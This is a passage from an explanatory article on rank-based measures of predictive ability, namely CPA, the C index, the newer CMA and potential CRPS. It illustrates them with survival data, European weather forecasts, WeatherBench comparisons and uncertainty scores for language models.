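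Survival past four years, the event for which bilirubin had the higher AUC, is one of these frames, and no frame carries as much as 1 per cent of the weight. Over all of them, albumin comes out slightly ahead. (The conflicting CPA of 0.77 for bilirubin in the paper's text equals its four-year AUC, so it is probably a copying error.)

The main limitation of the example is that Gneiting and Walz removed every patient whose survival time was censored, meaning that the record ended before the patient died. They did this to keep the illustration simple, and they say that a proper treatment of censoring is still needed. Patients who live long are more likely to outlast a study, so removing censored patients leaves too few long survivors. Gneiting and Walz conclude only that both markers help to predict survival.

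### Twelve years of European weather forecasts

Weather forecasts have no such gaps, since the outcome is eventually known for every day. Gneiting and Walz evaluated the high-resolution model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which simulates the physics of the atmosphere. They used its forecasts of temperature, wind speed and 24-hour precipitation, made one to five days ahead, from January 2007 to December 2018. The forecasts covered 55,521 grid boxes in and around Europe, or about 20 million cases a year for each variable and lead time. They compared the forecasts with outcomes from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather.

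Gneiting and Walz compared the model with persistence, a forecast that repeats the latest observation. The model had a considerably higher CPA for every variable and at every lead time. For example, for precipitation five days ahead in 2018, the model's CPA was 0.89 and that of persistence was 0.67. The model's CPA also rose steadily over the twelve years, while that of persistence fluctuated around a constant level. This makes it unlikely that the model's CPA rose merely because the weather became easier to predict.

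The absolute CPA values are harder to interpret, because each calculation pools all grid boxes and a full year. Many of the pairs consist of, say, a summer day in Spain and a winter day in Finland, and almost any forecast puts their temperatures in the right order. All the CPAs for temperature are above 0.95, even those for persistence. The difference in CPA between two forecasts is therefore more informative here than either value alone.

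The 2018 precipitation outcomes had 35,993 distinct values, and Gneiting and Walz considered a movie with that many frames too long to watch. Their version has 401 frames. It shows every 90th threshold, which gives 400 frames, and one more threshold next to a value shared by at least 1 per cent of the cases. CPA can still use all the thresholds.

### Small errors and poor rankings in the tropics

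The last study used WeatherBench, a dataset that Rasp and colleagues published in 2020 for comparing machine-learning weather models with physical ones. Gneiting and Walz evaluated three-day-ahead forecasts of the temperature about 1.5 kilometres up in 2017 and 2018. They compared the ECMWF model and two coarser physical models with persistence, a linear regression and a convolutional neural network, which learns patterns from gridded data. This time they computed each measure separately for every grid cell and then averaged over cells at the same latitude, so differences between warm and cold places could not raise CPA.

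WeatherBench ranks forecasts by root mean squared error. By this measure, every forecast does well near the equator, and even persistence is not far behind the ECMWF model. By contrast, CPA is low for all forecasts in the tropics. Both results occur because tropical temperatures hardly change from day to day. A forecast close to the usual temperature cannot be far off, but it takes great precision to tell which of two similar days will be warmer.

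An invented example with four days in each of two places shows how this can happen:

| | Temperatures | Forecasts | Root mean squared error | CPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tropical place | 20.1, 20.2, 20.3, 20.4 | 20.2, 20.3, 20.1, 20.4 | 0.12 | 0.7 |
| Temperate place | 2, 6, 10, 14 | 4, 5, 12, 13 | 1.58 | 1 |

The errors in the temperate place are about thirteen times as large, but they are small compared with the differences between the days, so the forecasts still put the days in the right order. Seasons have a similar effect in the real data, because any forecast that follows them will order most pairs of summer and winter days correctly.

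CPA also drops sharply between about 50 and 60 degrees south, a stormy belt that is almost entirely ocean. Gneiting and Walz suggest that data-driven models have trouble learning how the fast-moving low-pressure systems there behave. That explanation concerns early networks, and the physical models performed far better than those in the original WeatherBench comparison. Walz and colleagues write that data-driven models have since arguably overtaken the physical ones.

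Gneiting and Walz recommend reporting CPA or another rank measure alongside the root mean squared error, not instead of it. CPA does not penalize a forecast for being ten degrees too warm every day, while squared error alone can make a forecast look skilful in a place where there is little to predict. Other studies had paired squared error with the anomaly correlation coefficient, which correlates the forecast and observed departures from the usual weather for the time of year. But Rasp and colleagues had found that these two measures tend to give very similar results, so the second adds little. A rank measure uses only the order of the values and is more likely to reveal something that squared error misses. Gneiting and Walz compare this to reporting AUC alongside the Brier score for probability forecasts of yes-or-no events.

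## Tied outcomes, the C index and the successor to CPA

The C index is an older alternative to CPA that is popular in survival analysis. It is the share of concordant pairs among all pairs with different outcomes, with ties in the feature counting one half. For a yes-or-no outcome, both measures equal AUC, but they can differ when the outcome has more than two values. If there are no ties, CPA is a rescaled Spearman's rho, while the C index is (τ + 1)/2, where Kendall's tau (τ) is the number of concordant pairs minus the number of discordant pairs, divided by the number of all pairs.

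In the five-case data, seven pairs have different outcomes and the feature orders six of them correctly, so the C index is 6/7, or 0.86. If someone draws one of these pairs at random, the feature has an 86 per cent chance of ordering it correctly. Gneiting and Walz note that Mason and Weigel recommended the C index for administrative purposes in 2009 because it has this simple interpretation. Survival analysts also have methods for estimating the C index from censored data, but there are no such methods for CPA.

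CPA is a weighted average of AUCs and gives more weight to pairs whose outcomes are far apart. The C index cannot be written as such an average, at least if the weights depend only on the outcomes. If the outcome takes three values, there are two thresholds. Both separate a pair with the lowest and highest values, but only one separates a pair with neighbouring values. In any weighted average of the AUCs, a lowest-highest pair therefore counts as much as a lowest-middle pair and a middle-highest pair combined, whereas the C index counts all three equally.

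### Coarser and finer outcomes

CPA also changes less than the C index when the outcome is recorded more coarsely. Suppose the feature and outcome are jointly normal with a Pearson correlation of 0.8. If the outcome is recorded only as above or below the median, both measures equal the AUC, 0.883. With the exact outcome, the C index is 0.795 and CPA is 0.893. The C index falls because the finer scale adds many pairs with nearly equal outcomes, which are hard to order, and it gives all pairs equal weight. CPA gives these pairs little weight.

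Gneiting and Walz worked out this comparison for every correlation from 0 to 1. The C index for the exact outcome is 0.90 to 1 times its value for the balanced yes-or-no outcome, and the same ratio for CPA is 1 to 1.016. They also simulated about a million cases and divided the outcome into 2, 4, 8 and more equal groups, until every case had its own value. CPA varied considerably less than the C index as the number of groups increased. This matters when the number of categories is an arbitrary feature of a questionnaire or an instrument.

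For positively correlated normal data, Spearman's rho is always larger than Kendall's tau (0.79 against 0.59 in the example), so CPA is larger than the C index. A higher CPA therefore does not mean that the feature did better by CPA. CPA and the C index usually agree on which of two features is better. Gneiting and Walz print the inequality between rho and tau the wrong way round in one place, as do Walz and colleagues, but the values they report are in the correct order.

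### The difficulty with ties

CPA measures the distance between two outcomes in classes, so consecutive outcome values are always 1 apart, however many cases share a value. For example, if six of ten days are dry and the other four have different amounts of rain, the distance from dry to the lightest rain is 1, and so is the distance from the lightest rain to the next amount, even though six days are dry and only one has the lightest rain.

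A single case can also change CPA. If 999,999 cases are divided equally among three outcome values, the two thresholds have equal weights. With an AUC of 0.7 at the lower threshold and 0.9 at the upper one, CPA is 0.80. Adding one case with an outcome between the second and third values creates a third threshold. The three weights are almost equal, and two of the thresholds have an AUC of about 0.9, so CPA rises to 0.83. If such an outcome occurs about once in a million cases, CPA depends on whether the sample includes one.

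Walz and colleagues point out that CPA was defined only for samples, with no corresponding population quantity. They do not believe that anyone can find one, except in settings where CPA equals their new measure, but they offer no proof. For an outcome with a small, fixed set of values, an obvious candidate replaces the class sizes with the probabilities of the values. This approach does not extend to outcomes in general, and without a population value it is unclear what a confidence interval for CPA should cover.

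### Distance by mid rank

The new measure, the coefficient of monotone association (CMA), replaces the class number of the outcome by its mid rank:

$$\mathrm{CMA} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\mathrm{cov}(\mathrm{rk}(y),\mathrm{rk}(x))}{\mathrm{cov}(\mathrm{rk}(y),\mathrm{rk}(y))}+1\right).$$

The distance between two outcomes is now the difference between their mid ranks, which reflects how many cases lie between them. In the five-case data, the three cases with outcome 1 share the mid rank 2, D has rank 4 and E has rank 5. The three measures therefore weight the seven pairs differently:

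| | C index | CMA | CPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of A, B, C paired with D | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Each of A, B, C paired with E | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| D paired with E | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total over seven pairs | 7 | 16 | 10 |
| Lost on the pair C and D | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Value | 6/7 = 0.857 | 7/8 = 0.875 | 9/10 = 0.900 |

CMA is still a weighted average of AUCs. The mid rank rises by $(n_c+n_{c+1})/2$ from class c to the next class. The distance between two outcomes is the sum of the steps between them, so each pair counts once at every threshold that separates it, multiplied by the length of the step there. The weight of a threshold is therefore proportional to

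$$\frac{n_c+n_{c+1}}{2}\,(n_1+\dots+n_c)(n_{c+1}+\dots+n_m).$$

In the example, the threshold at 2 has a step of 2 and separates six pairs, which gives 2 × 6 = 12. The threshold at 3 has a step of 1 and separates four pairs, which gives 1 × 4 = 4. The weights are therefore 12/16 and 4/16, and the weighted average is 12/16 × 5/6 + 4/16 × 1 = 7/8, as before. Walz and colleagues write out the average only for continuous outcomes and for classes of equal size, but this algebra covers every case. A universal ROC curve with these weights would have CMA as its area.

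CMA equals CPA if the outcome is yes or no, if all outcomes differ, or if all classes have the same size. It therefore keeps CPA's link to Spearman's rho and, for equal groups, its low sensitivity to coarsening. The one extra case among a million leaves CMA at 0.80, because it hardly changes any mid rank. But someone who cares mostly about the amount of rain on wet days might prefer CPA, because in the ten-day rain example the threshold between dry and wet has 34 per cent of the weight in CPA and 65 per cent in CMA.

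### Why a symmetric measure cannot work

CMA equals 1 exactly when the outcome is a nondecreasing function of the feature. Walz and colleagues call this the perfect monotone predictor property. The C index also has it, but Spearman's rho does not. For example, if the feature values 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 are paired with the outcomes 1, 1, 1, 2 and 3, CMA is 1, but Spearman's rho, the correlation between the mid ranks, is only 0.89.

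No symmetric measure can have this property. The feature in this example determines the outcome, so the measure would have to be 1. With the roles swapped, it would have to be below 1, because outcome 1 occurs with three different feature values. CMA is 1 in the first direction and 0.9 in the second.

CMA is 1/2 when the feature and the outcome are independent, but it can also be 1/2 when they are dependent. For example, if the outcome tends to be highest for middling values of the feature, the rising and falling parts of the relationship can cancel.

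### Comparing two features

Because CMA has a population value, ordinary statistical inference is possible. Walz and colleagues prove a central limit theorem for it. For $n$ independent cases from one population, the sample CMA is approximately normally distributed around the true CMA, with a typical error proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$. When feature and outcome are unrelated and have no ties, the standard deviation is about $1/(2\sqrt{n})$. With 100 cases, such a feature will therefore have a CMA between roughly 0.4 and 0.6 in 95 per cent of samples.

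The comparison of two features on the same cases needs more care, because their coefficients rise and fall together. DeLong, DeLong and Clarke-Pearson solved this problem for AUC in 1988, and Walz and colleagues extend their test to any ordered outcome. The test statistic is

$$\frac{\mathrm{CMA}_1-\mathrm{CMA}_2}{\sqrt{v_1+v_2-2v_{12}}},$$

where $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the estimated variances of the two coefficients and $v_{12}$ is their covariance. If the features are equally good, the statistic has roughly a standard normal distribution. Features that make the same mistakes have a large covariance, so even a small difference between them can be significant. There is a similar test for the C index, and a version for more than two features.

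To check the test, Walz and colleagues simulated pairs of features that were equally good by construction, with 100,000 data sets at each of five sample sizes from 50 to 5,000. A valid test should then give p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, and theirs did almost exactly, even with 50 cases. The method usually recommended for comparing two Spearman correlations, which treats them as Pearson correlations, gave too many p-values near 0 and 1 at every sample size, so it would produce false positives too often. When they rounded all the values to whole numbers to create ties, the new test still worked well. The simulations did not measure how often the test detects a real difference.

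### Uncertainty measures for language models

Walz and colleagues applied CMA to the data of Huang and colleagues, whose comparison of uncertainty measures had depended on the threshold for counting an answer as correct. CMA needs no threshold because it uses the answers' quality scores directly. The data cover five uncertainty measures, four quality scores, three language models (Llama-2-7b, its chat version and GPT-3.5-turbo) and three question sets, which makes 180 combinations.

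The values range from 0.41 to 0.79. On two of the question sets, TriviaQA and NQ-open, all 120 values are above 1/2, so higher uncertainty tends to go with worse answers. On the third, SQuAD, many values for the two Llama models are below 1/2. Walz and colleagues suggest that this is because SQuAD tests reading comprehension, where a model may also be unsure how to word its answer. Every value above 0.500, including one of 0.504, is significantly above 1/2 at the 1 per cent level, but with 10,570 questions even a difference too small to be useful can be significant.

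CMA removes the need to choose a threshold, but users must still choose a quality score. For GPT-3.5 on TriviaQA, the negative log-probability of the answer is the best of the five uncertainty measures when the score is the answer's similarity to the reference as computed by BERT, a neural network (0.715, though its lead is not significant). It is second under ROUGE-L, which measures shared word sequences (0.783), and last under METEOR, another word-matching score (0.621). Walz and colleagues see "a certain robustness" to the choice of score, which holds between the two ROUGE scores but not across BERT, ROUGE-L and METEOR.

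Huang and colleagues had proposed the rank calibration error, which measures departures from the rule that expected quality should fall as uncertainty rises. It is only loosely related to CMA in these data, as expected, because an uncertainty measure can follow the rule on average and still order individual answers barely better than chance. Walz and colleagues find CMA easier to interpret, since 1/2 always means random guessing and CMA equals AUC when answers are simply right or wrong. The models in the study date from 2023 or earlier, so it is a better guide to CMA than to which uncertainty measure suits current models.

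### Rain forecasts in WeatherBench 2

CMA and CPA differ for outcomes such as rainfall because many days share the value zero. Walz and colleagues compared day-ahead forecasts of 24-hour precipitation for 2020 from GraphCast, a data-driven model, and the ECMWF high-resolution model, both run from the same initial conditions. The forecasts came from WeatherBench 2, the successor to the data set in the earlier study. Each grid cell had 732 forecasts, and the test allowed for dependence between successive ones.

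GraphCast did better near the equator and the ECMWF model did better towards the poles. Both did far better than persistence and climatology (the usual weather for the place and season), and the difference between the two models was small by comparison. The pattern may arise because developers weight errors by area when they train data-driven models, which gives little weight to the polar regions. Walz and colleagues also speculate that developers of physical models have neglected the tropics because nearly all of them live at middle latitudes. The polar result is less certain, because the ERA5 data used as the truth can be poor for precipitation there.

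Of the two simple forecasts, climatology had the lower root mean squared error because it avoids large misses. Persistence scored higher on CMA and the C index because it contains some information about which days will be wet.

### Potential ability in the outcome's own units

CMA, like CPA, ignores how many millimetres or degrees separate two outcomes. Gneiting, Biegert and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic measures afford fair comparisons of AIWP and NWP model output*, propose a measure of potential ability that takes these distances into account. It is based on the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which evaluates forecasts that are probability distributions. The CRPS adds up the Brier scores for the events "outcome at most z" over all thresholds z and has the same unit as the outcome. The potential CRPS of a single-number forecast is the lowest average CRPS that can be achieved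 on the evaluation data by converting each number into a distribution, under the condition that a higher number never gets a lower distribution.

In the five-case data, the feature puts only C and D in the wrong order. The method gives each of them a 50% chance of outcome 1 and a 50% chance of outcome 2, and predicts the other three cases exactly. C and D each score 0.25, so the potential CRPS is 0.5/5 = 0.1. A perfect score is 0, and ignoring the feature would give 0.4. If the outcomes of D and E were 20 and 30 instead of 2 and 3, CPA, CMA and the C index would not change, but the potential CRPS would rise to 1.9, because confusing 1 with 20 is a larger error than confusing 1 with 2. Rescaling the feature would still not change the potential CRPS.

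The potential CRPS was intended to compare weather models fairly. Developers often train data-driven models to minimize squared error, so ranking by squared error may favour them over physical models. On the potential CRPS, GraphCast still beat the ECMWF model for pressure, temperature and wind at every lead time from one to ten days when both started from the same initial conditions. The ECMWF model's potential CRPS was also close to the actual CRPS of the centre's operational probability forecasts. The method has two practical limits. It fits the distributions to the same data it evaluates, which makes every forecast score slightly too well, and it suits samples of hundreds to a few thousand cases.

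Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, restrict the score to values beyond a threshold. Data-driven models performed better in most settings, even for record-breaking weather, whereas Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that physical models predict records better. Biegert and colleagues think the results differ mainly because data-driven models' forecasts of extremes are too moderate. A measure of potential ability does not penalize this as long as higher forecasts go with higher outcomes, but a user who waits for the forecast itself to cross a warning level would miss the event.

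### Uptake since 2021

Gneiting and Walz wrote in 2021 that ROC movies, universal ROC curves and CPA were "bound to supersede" ordinary ROC curves and AUC in many applications. Their later work does not show this happening. Gneiting and colleagues still reported CPA in September 2025, alongside the potential CRPS, but by June 2026 Walz and colleagues had replaced it with CMA. Walz and colleagues use neither ROC movies nor universal ROC curves in their two case studies, and they describe AUC as used everywhere for yes-or-no outcomes. All these papers come from one circle of researchers, so they don't show how widely others have adopted the tools. CPA is available in Python and as an R package. Walz and colleagues have released Python code for CMA and intend to turn it into packages for both languages.
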